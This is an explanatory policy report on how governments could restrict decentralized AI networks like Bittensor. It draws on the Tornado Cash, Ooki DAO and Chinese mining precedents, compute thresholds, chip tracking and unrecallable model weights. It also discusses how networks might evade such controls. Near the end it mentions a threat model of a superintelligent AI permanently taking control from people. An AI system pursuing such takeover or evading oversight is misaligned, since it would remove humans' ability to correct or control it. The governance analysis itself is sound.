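Six users of Tornado Cash sued the Treasury over its sanctions and won on appeal in November 2024. The sanctions relied on a law that lets the president block property in which a foreigner has an interest. *Van Loon v. TREA* (Willett, 2024), the appeal court's opinion, held that the unchangeable contracts were nobody's property because nobody could own, control or alter them. The trial court had compared the contracts to a vending machine, but the appeal judges answered that a vending machine has an owner, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) explains.

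The victory was narrow. OFAC had listed 37 contracts, and at least 20 of them, including the pools, were unchangeable. Somebody could still change others, such as the register of middlemen who pay users' transaction fees. The users had sued only over the unchangeable contracts, according to Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC's Tornado Cash Sanctions* (2024). The court also left open whether OFAC could sanction Tornado Cash as an organisation, as Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change* notes. Willett wrote that Congress might update the law.

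The U.S. Department of the Treasury could have tested those points but lifted the sanctions instead. It told the trial court in its *Notice* (2025) that it had removed Tornado Cash from the list on 21 March 2025. The department cited a review of the "novel legal and policy issues" involved, as quoted in Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit's Decision*. The removal covered both the website and the contracts. One developer, Roman Semenov, stayed on the list, according to *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash*, a statement from the DeFi Education Fund, a crypto advocacy group.

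This ruling wouldn't protect Bittensor's chain today, because the holders of the sudo key can change its software. For the ruling to apply, the developers would have to make that software impossible to change. Even then, it would cover only the software and not the miners' graphics processors, which plainly have owners.

### The developers' trials

The pools kept running, but their developers faced prison. Dutch police arrested one of them, Alexey Pertsev, two days after the sanctions. In 2024 a Dutch court sentenced him to five years and four months for money laundering, and he appealed.

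American prosecutors charged Semenov and the third developer, Roman Storm, in August 2023. Two years later, a Manhattan jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. After five days of deliberation, the jurors could not agree on two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*. The sanctions charge is based on prosecutors' claim that he kept operating Tornado Cash after August 2022. Storm may be tried again on that charge, although an appeal court found the sanctions unlawful, at least as they applied to the pools.

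Prosecutors asked for a retrial in October 2026, but the judge set it for 26 April 2027, according to CVJ.CH's *Tornado Cash*. She had yet to rule on Storm's request to overturn his conviction, which she heard in April 2026. The conviction carries up to five years in prison, and the two open charges up to 20 years each. His lawyers also rely on a unanimous Supreme Court judgment of March 2026 about an internet provider whose customers infringed copyright. The justices held that the provider was liable only if it intended the infringement, for example by encouraging it or tailoring its service to it, and that knowing about it was not enough.

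That argument could matter to anyone who writes software for an AI network knowing some people will misuse it. Storm's one conviction matters less to them because it concerns moving other people's money.

Anonymity offers developers limited protection. In September 2026 an appeal court upheld the conviction of Roman Sterlingov, who ran Bitcoin Fog, an older mixing service. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, the court accepted the forensic evidence linking him to the service as reliable enough. Bittensor's three keyholders, whose names are not public, could face the same kind of investigation.

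### Ooki DAO and the liability of voters

A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is a group that makes decisions through votes recorded on a blockchain, usually weighted by how many tokens each voter holds. Ooki DAO ran software that let people bet on cryptocurrency prices with borrowed money. The company bZeroX had run the software until August 2021, using administrator keys that could change the code, suspend trading and move customers' funds. It then handed control to the token holders.

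The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates such trading in the United States, sued the DAO in 2022, alleging that the founders had made the transfer to escape regulation. Nobody defended the DAO in court. In Blockworks' *Ooki DAO loses to CFTC after refusal to contest case*, a lawyer at Grayscale explains that anyone who appeared might have identified themselves as a member and become personally liable.

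In its *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Ooki DAO was an unincorporated association, a group of people who act together for a common purpose without forming a company. Commodity trading law counts an association as a person, so the CFTC could sue it. The court also found that the token holders controlled the keys, and through them the software. It imposed a penalty of $643,542, the legal maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations.

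The judge also ordered the website's removal and wrote that this might be the only way to give the rest of his order any effect. CFTC (2023) reported that the order bound any company that hosted the site or registered its domain name.

The case is a weak precedent because nobody disputed the CFTC's factual claims, so the judge had to accept them. He also didn't rule that each token holder owed the penalty. The CFTC had moved closer to that position in its settlement with bZeroX, which held the two founders liable, as members, for the DAO's debts. Ifrah Law's *CFTC Wins Suit Against DAO with Potential Broad Implications for DAO Ecosystem* quotes the CFTC's test, under which a holder becomes a member by voting tokens to affect a decision. Someone who owned tokens but never voted them would have a better defence.

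TAO holders can't currently vote on upgrades, so most of them resemble Ooki's passive holders. The keyholders are in much the same position as bZeroX was with its administrator keys, and so are subnet owners, who write their subnets' rules. The planned voting system would add 32 people with the power to cancel changes. Under the CFTC's test, giving voters control would increase the number of people a regulator could sue.

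A regulator would still need to show that the network had broken a law. Ooki ran a trading platform without the registration that American law had long required. A government acting against an AI network would need a rule that covers what the network does, such as an export control like the one used against Anthropic.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China targeted the hardware that runs Bitcoin. In May 2021 a committee of its State Council announced a crackdown on Bitcoin mining, and over the next few weeks provincial governments closed the mines, in some places by cutting off their electricity. Cambridge University's Centre for Alternative Finance estimated that China had about 46 percent of the world's Bitcoin mining power in April. The network's total computing speed fell by roughly half between mid-May and early July.

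By the end of the year it was back at its old level. Many miners had sold or shipped their machines abroad, especially to the United States, whose share of the world's mining power rose from 17 percent in April 2021 to 38 percent in January 2022. Kazakhstan's share rose from 8 to 13 percent. China's share, which Cambridge had estimated at zero in July, was back to about 21 percent. The researchers locate miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise, so some miners in China had probably never stopped.

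Bitcoin's design helped it recover. About every two weeks the software adjusts the difficulty of its puzzles to the computing power available, and in July 2021 it cut the difficulty by 28 percent. The remaining miners shared the same supply of new bitcoins among fewer machines, so each machine earned more. This gave miners outside China good reason to buy the equipment that Chinese miners were selling.

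China drove most Bitcoin mining out of the country, at least for a while, but did not stop the network. Blocks came more slowly for a few weeks, and payments continued.

### If exchanges dropped the token

Bittensor's miners pay for electricity and rented chips in ordinary money, so they need buyers for the TAO they earn. If American exchanges stopped listing TAO, miners could sell it on foreign exchanges or directly to other people, but with fewer buyers the price would probably fall. A 22 percent fall in TAO's price in April 2026 didn't stop the network, but a delisting could be worse because miners would lose places to sell as well as income.

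If the token's price fell by 60 percent, as TORN's did, the miners' budget would shrink from about $103 million a year at the mid-November price to $41 million. At $3 an hour per chip, the miners of a leading subnet could then rent about 100 chips instead of 260, which is fewer than the 160 or so used for Covenant-72B.

As in Bitcoin, miners would leave until the pay, split among fewer of them, covered the costs of those who stayed. This adjustment protects a payment ledger better than a training run. Bitcoin can record the same payments with half the machines because its puzzles get easier, but training a given model takes the same number of operations however many machines remain. A run that kept 40 percent of its chips would therefore take two and a half times as long.

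A served model could last longer, because customers who valued it could keep paying for it. Chutes receives a crypto-token subsidy worth very roughly $3 per million text tokens processed, and a 60 percent fall in the crypto token's price would reduce this to about $1.20. Chutes would then have to raise its prices or serve fewer people. Published weights would be unaffected, since they cost almost nothing to store.

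### If websites and developers disappeared

Losing its websites would hurt a served model the most. Ordinary customers reach a service like Chutes through an app, a website or a marketplace such as OpenRouter, and a court can give orders to the companies that run them. Tornado Cash kept about a quarter of its weekly transactions after its main sites went down. But exchanges were blocking it at the same time and users had reason to fear legal trouble, so it isn't possible to tell how much of the drop came from losing the websites alone.

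A training run doesn't need public visitors. Its twenty or so peers have technical skills and could agree on a new place to download the software, although they would also need somewhere to exchange their updates. Once people have copied a model's weights, closing the original download page only makes the weights harder to find.

Losing developers would disrupt training most. Tornado Cash could run without its developers because it was a finished program that did one simple job, but Covenant's training run depended on adjustments by its staff. If police had arrested the staff halfway through, the peers would have had to agree on who should make the next decision. A subnet that serves models also needs people to add new models and fix faults, though it could probably run for some time on its existing software.

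Governments could pursue the miners too. A validator needs a miner's internet address to send it work, so an investigator with access to a validator's records could often trace the miner to a hosting company.

### If governments gave orders to the chain's operators

For now, an order to the Rao Foundation would be enough to stop Bittensor's chain. Suppose TAO holders later chose 20 independent operators in several countries, who took turns adding a block every 12 seconds. A government would then need almost all of them to cooperate to keep one subnet's scores off the chain, because a single willing operator could record the scores every four minutes and the payment formula runs only about every 72 minutes.

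Fewer operators would be needed to stop the entire chain, since that takes only a third of the voting weight. The operators could also refuse to finalise any block that contained the banned subnet's scores. Ethereum's operators could have done something similar against Tornado Cash, but Brownworth and colleagues found no sign that they tried.

### Why AI networks are easier to disrupt

Running a smart contract takes very little computing power. About 7,500 machines held copies of Ethereum's ledger when the New York Fed paper appeared, and any of them could easily process a Tornado Cash withdrawal. Each Covenant-72B peer needed an eight-chip server, which far fewer people can supply, so a peer that a government removes is harder to replace than an Ethereum machine.

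Bitcoin's miners could also move more easily. Their machines need cheap electricity but exchange very little data, so they can run in a warehouse in a remote part of Kazakhstan. And because the machines can only mine, their owners had to relocate them, sell them to another miner or scrap them. When an AI network becomes illegal, a server's owner has the easier option of leaving the network and renting the server to somebody else. Many AI miners rent their hardware from cloud companies, which can end the lease.

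AI miners would be harder to catch than Bitcoin miners in one respect. An inspector who finds a warehouse full of Bitcoin machines knows what they are for, but a server working for a banned subnet looks much like one running a company's chatbot. A government would therefore have to investigate what a server was doing and could not just ban the equipment.

### Could a network outlast its token's listing?

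Supporters of these networks can point out that Tornado Cash and Bitcoin kept running despite all of this pressure. A network without a home country could move to friendlier countries, as Bitcoin's miners did, and if its token became worthless, it could pay its miners in bitcoin or a dollar-backed token. Some participants might carry on out of conviction. Brownworth and colleagues found that blocks with Tornado Cash transactions brought in lower fees than other blocks, and concluded that the operators who accepted them acted on principle.

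That last point does not apply well to AI. Some operators may simply have been outside American jurisdiction, and including an unpopular transaction costs an operator almost nothing. A peer with eight chips rented at $3 an hour each, by contrast, spends $576 a day. Folding@home's volunteers donated computing power, but each gave a small amount, and they were helping to study disease.

Paying miners in another currency would work only if the network had that currency to spend. Bittensor issues its own TAO, but it would have to earn bitcoins or dollars from customers. A service like Chutes might earn enough to keep some of its miners. A training run produces nothing to sell until it finishes, so it would need donors or investors to fund months of computing.

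Whether miners can move abroad also depends on what other governments do. Bitcoin's miners recovered quickly because the United States and Kazakhstan let them in. If the United States acted alone against an AI network, miners elsewhere could probably keep it going at a smaller size, provided they had the chips.

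## Acting on the chips and the model weights

Miners who moved abroad to escape a ban would still need chips. Compute governance uses this dependence to regulate AI through the chips and data centres it needs. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and developers have usually gathered thousands of these chips in one place to train a large model. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest training runs in 2025 at well over 100 megawatts, enough for about 80,000 households, and a site that draws this much power is hard to hide for long. Computing power is also convenient to regulate because developers can estimate it before training starts, whereas they can't test a model's abilities until it exists.

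Covenant-72B needed no such site. About twenty peers at a time ran the servers that held its roughly 160 chips, so no single owner could account for the whole run. But the run was inconspicuous mainly because it was small, and the same chips in one room would have attracted no more attention. A frontier run takes tens of thousands of chips, all of which someone has to buy or rent even if they are spread across many sites.

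An open network also has to advertise its training runs so that strangers can join. Templar's software, payment records and peer updates were public. Covenant AI estimated the size of the run from the number of active miners, and a regulator could have made a similar estimate during training. Deciding whom to hold responsible, and in which country, would have been harder.

Much of the research concerns a different case, in which a developer wants to train in secret. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concludes that distributed training could undermine rules designed to detect only large clusters, so regulators must write rules that can detect and prevent it.

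*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that within a decade governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training physically if distributed training keeps growing. It also discusses a broader objection by Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure. One reply, suggested by Kryś and colleagues' work, is that the new methods reduce how much data the chips exchange but not how many operations they must perform. Frontier training therefore still takes vast numbers of specialised chips, which are much easier to count than computers in general.

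### Covenant-72B and the thresholds

Three sets of rules, two of them in force, use a training run's total FLOP to decide which models they cover. The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is as capable as the most advanced ones and poses a systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties to test and secure the model.

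California's Senate Bill 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

MIRI, which believes that AI much smarter than people would probably cause human extinction, wants far lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and require official approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

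| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Covenant-72B as a multiple of it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty, monitoring | 10²² | 48 | Needs approval |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 4.8 | Covered |
| MIRI's draft treaty, ban | 10²⁴ | 0.48 | Not banned |
| EU, presumed systemic risk | 10²⁵ | 0.048 | Not presumed |
| California, frontier model | 10²⁶ | 0.0048 | Not covered |

These results don't depend on an exact count of FLOP. Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, and adding the work that Gauntlet left out of the updates would raise the total only to about 7 × 10²³. The trillion-weight model that Teutonic planned would have taken about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train on the same amount of text. That is enough for the treaty to ban the model, but not enough for the EU to presume that it poses a systemic risk.

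The AI Act is therefore the only one of the three laws that covers Covenant-72B today, and it imposes few requirements. Lidin and colleagues released the model under the open-source Apache licence. Providers of such open models don't have to prepare technical documentation for officials or for companies that build on the model, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. All providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training text.

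A provider can lose these exemptions by charging for access to the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). The tests concern what users pay, so a provider would probably not lose the exemptions by paying the peers in tokens.

Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the amendments of July 2026 delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems but not its rules for general-purpose models. The Commission gained the power to enforce the general-purpose rules on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million. Covenant-72B's weights are public, so the Commission could evaluate the model without anyone's cooperation.

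The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. It has no reason to do so for a model only as capable as those of 2023.

The thresholds work less well when a network improves somebody else's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes a provider only if the extra training takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A network that improved it would have a provider's duties only after about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of further training, almost three times the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

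California's law adds the computing power used in later training to the original total. But it defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power, so it probably wouldn't cover a group that only improved a company's model. Both laws could therefore fail to cover post-training, the work that scattered machines do best.

### Who would be the provider

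Under EU law, a model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and releases it under their own name or trademark. For Covenant-72B, the provider is almost certainly Covenant AI, which designed the training run, chose the training text and published the weights. When several parties develop a model together, the provider is typically the coordinator or the group, depending on the facts and their contracts. The law firm Freshfields reads the guidelines the same way. Hosting the weights does not make Hugging Face the provider. Covenant's exit from Bittensor in April 2026 probably makes no difference, since the provider's duties fall on whoever released the model.

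The peers are poor candidates because they supplied computing power for somebody else's design and released nothing under their own names. California's law covers a person who initiated the training of a frontier model as well as one who trained it, so it could apply to a subnet owner who starts a large run but performs none of the calculations.

It would be much harder to decide who is legally responsible for a true peer-to-peer training run. Suppose anonymous peers wrote the software together, voted on every change and posted the finished weights under a pseudonym. Under the guidelines, the responsible party would be the collaboration itself, but a court may not recognise strangers without a contract as an organisation, and a regulator would have to find somebody to pay any fine. An American court did treat Ooki DAO as an association, but the DAO never appeared to defend the case.

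There would also be nobody to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The Code matters because there are no official technical standards yet that would give providers a legal presumption of compliance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, notes that the Commission had not requested them.

The EU could still turn to businesses that use the model. A company that builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU has its own duties under the Act. If the original developer has explicitly excluded use in the EU, that company also becomes the model's provider. Regulators could therefore keep an ownerless model out of many commercial products without finding the people who trained it, though this would not affect private use.

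### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would locate existing AI chips, record new ones as manufacturers produce them, and check how owners use them. Anyone with more computing power in one place than 16 H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Each of Covenant's peers had at least eight B200s, a newer and much faster chip, so a typical peer would probably have exceeded the limit.

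MIRI's *Summary*, an outline of the institute's research on verifying AI agreements, recommends tracking chips rather than data centres. Many data centres don't train AI, and the chips come through a narrow supply chain. Tracking chips also works better when training is spread across many sites, because a chip stays on the register when its owner moves it.

The simplest way to check a register is to send inspectors. They would count the chips, look for tampering and install cameras, much as American and Russian inspectors checked each other's nuclear weapons under the START treaties. Inspections could begin almost immediately with current technology, but the inspectors would need physical access.

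Chips could also help confirm their location by exchanging messages with servers at known places. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent its message, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers narrow down the area. MIRI cautions that manufacturers would first have to make chips more resistant to tampering.

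A chip's location doesn't reveal what it is being used for. Data centres could keep logs of their chips' activity, and inspectors could re-run a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. Bittensor's validators do something similar when they run their own copy of a model to check a miner's answer. Inspectors would also have to protect trade secrets, since the logs might expose a company's code or training data.

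Rahman's countermeasures also include forensic accounting, which means tracing money to find undeclared activity. People who buy or rent large numbers of chips leave behind invoices and bank payments. A token network's public ledger also shows what each account has earned, and an exchange that has checked a customer's identity can often connect that person to an account.

Whistleblowers are on both Scher's and Rahman's lists. In a company they are usually employees, and California's law treats protecting them as a key part of transparency. A network of strangers has few employees who could report problems, but anyone can join it, which partly makes up for this. An investigator could join a training run like Templar's as an ordinary peer, download the current model and test it during training.

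Open networks are thus easier to watch than a company that trains in secret. The main obstacle to the treaty is that governments currently lack the will to adopt it, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. They also concede that it would mean giving up some useful AI, risk leaking sensitive information and create some openings for authoritarian abuse, although they think the present course carries a greater risk of such abuse. This would hardly reassure supporters of Bittensor, because a coalition that could inspect every sizeable cluster of chips would have more power over AI than the American government showed in June 2026.

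### What each lever could reach

| Lever | Training run | Served model or agent | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | Limit future runs abroad | Limit future capacity abroad | Leave copies untouched |
| Chip tracking and inspection | Work best on large runs | Could limit a large service, but not one agent | Leave copies untouched |
| Duties on cloud companies | Can remove rented servers | Can remove rented servers | Leave copies untouched |
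| Duties on the provider | Work if somebody manages the run | Work if the provider runs the service | Work before release |
| Removal by hosts | Can interrupt shared storage | Little effect on miners who have the file | Makes new copies harder to find |

Export controls affect only future sales, so they act slowly and can't stop a training run that has already begun. They also don't prevent owners in permitted countries from contributing their chips to a network. Kryś and colleagues still expect the controls to matter for the foreseeable future, since computing power will remain an advantage however developers arrange it. They suggest that officials look more closely at memory speed and at the equipment that links chips inside a server. Very fast memory often makes up nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips.

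A cloud company can act much faster by cutting off a customer. Know-your-customer rules, which governments already apply to banks, would require it to verify who rents large amounts of computing power. Transformer reports that these companies already collect data on how heavily customers use their machines and networks. But each company sees only the servers it rents out, so companies would have to share information to detect a run spread across several providers. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that work on customer checks and monitoring was moving too slowly.

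Such rules would also catch innocent customers, since twenty companies that rent eight-chip servers may have nothing to do with one another. Open networks reduce this problem because investigators can start from their public records. Without those records, a cloud company would have to watch every large customer closely.

Chip rules designed to prevent training may not stop a dangerous service. MIRI suggests developing chips that can run models but not train them. These would let people keep using existing AI under a treaty that stops new training, but they would also run harmful models. To stop the service, inspectors would need to know which model was running.

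A single agent is even harder to stop through hardware, because it may need only one server. If that server is rented, the cloud company can switch it off once somebody identifies it. Chip tracking would do little to identify the server, since one busy server is unremarkable.

### Copies that nobody can recall

The EU can order a provider to recall a model. A car maker can recall its cars because it has records of who bought them and can repair each one, but a model's publisher has no such records for downloaded weights and cannot repair each copy. The file works without contacting its publisher, and its owner can make unlimited perfect copies.

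At 16 bits per weight, Covenant-72B takes up about 145 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary external drive. Every peer needed the whole model to take part, so copies existed before the official release, and an order to Hugging Face would have come too late to keep the weights within one organisation. In IOTA, by contrast, each miner holds only some of the layers. Whoever assembles the complete model may have the only full copy for a while, and an order to that person could keep the weights from spreading.

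Hosts can still slow a model's spread by removing it, because most users download from a few well-known sites and many would give up if they couldn't find it there. Removal also makes it harder to find corrections and newer versions. It works best before a model has attracted much attention.

Someone with a copy of the weights may still be unable to run the model for thousands of people. To generate each token, a computer running a model like Covenant-72B has to read all of the weights from memory. Compressed to 8 bits per weight, they occupy about 73 gigabytes. An ordinary desktop computer with enough memory reads roughly 90 gigabytes a second, so it would generate about one token a second. A B200 chip reads about 8,000 gigabytes a second and could generate more than 100. It can also generate tokens for many customers each time it reads the weights, which widens the gap.

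Chutes reportedly processed about 21 billion tokens a day, or 243,000 a second. If a tenth of those tokens were output and the model were Covenant-72B, processing them all would take around 20,000 desktop computers. Controlling specialised chips can therefore limit mass use, as Kryś and colleagues argue. This control is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. It is also weak against a patient individual, who may need only one machine to prepare a cyberattack.

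### Acting early or waiting

Early intervention is easier because control is still concentrated. Few companies make the chips, three people share Bittensor's sudo key, and one company managed the largest documented training run carried out by strangers. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to become harder to enforce the longer it is delayed, as chips spread and more suppliers learn to make them. Verification methods also take time to develop, and MIRI wants researchers to solve the main problems before governments need the solutions.

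The objection is that early rules would burden projects that pose little danger. California's legislators addressed this in the findings at the start of their law, where they wrote that it should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They added that these companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need further legislation.

MIRI's more cautious limit would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, which would prevent anyone from training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 or of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. They also expect better methods to make models trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable over time, so the treaty would restrict some AI research as well. Teutonic-I is a possible example of such progress,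 since its publisher reports better scores than Covenant-72B's with an eighth of the weights, though nobody has confirmed the scores.

Governments that wait may lose some of the controls they are counting on. Steeves plans for the founders' group to give up its keys by around December 2027. After that, governments could no longer pause the chain by ordering three people to do it, so they would lose a quick way to interrupt the miners' pay. They would lose more if future runs also had no managers, because there would be nobody they could simply order to stop training. But the sudo key never let anyone switch off miners' servers, and the network will still need chips after the key is gone.

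Regulators have options between a ban and doing nothing. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, a California state department must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. The EU can already designate a capable model that falls below its threshold. Both arrangements leave small projects alone until there is evidence of danger, but officials must find that evidence before the weights are public. If the training run is open, they could test the model at intervals during training, as any peer can, because waiting for the release announcement would leave them no time to act.

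### Building defences

Restricting the networks would still let advanced capabilities spread by other routes, such as published weights and distillation. Defences such as repairing vulnerable software work wherever the attacker got the model, even if it is a copy that nobody can recall. For these reasons Kryś and colleagues, like other researchers, call for more work on society's resilience to AI.

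Defenders can use the time before models as capable as the best private ones become available to everyone. Anthropic tried this in June 2026 when it first gave Mythos 5 to partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Open-weight models are only months behind the frontier, so the companies that release them determine how much time defenders have. Today's training networks are years behind, so they hardly shorten that time.

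Defences also have limits. Finding a flaw in a hospital's software helps only if the hospital installs the fix, and attackers may need just one unpatched system. Restricting large runs could give defenders more time, so a government might reasonably restrict them and strengthen defences as well.

Scher and colleagues would not accept defences alone, because they worry most about a superintelligent system permanently taking control from people. On that view, a government has to prevent the training run. A government mainly worried about hacking has less reason to restrict networks at their present size, and might do more good by paying for software repairs.
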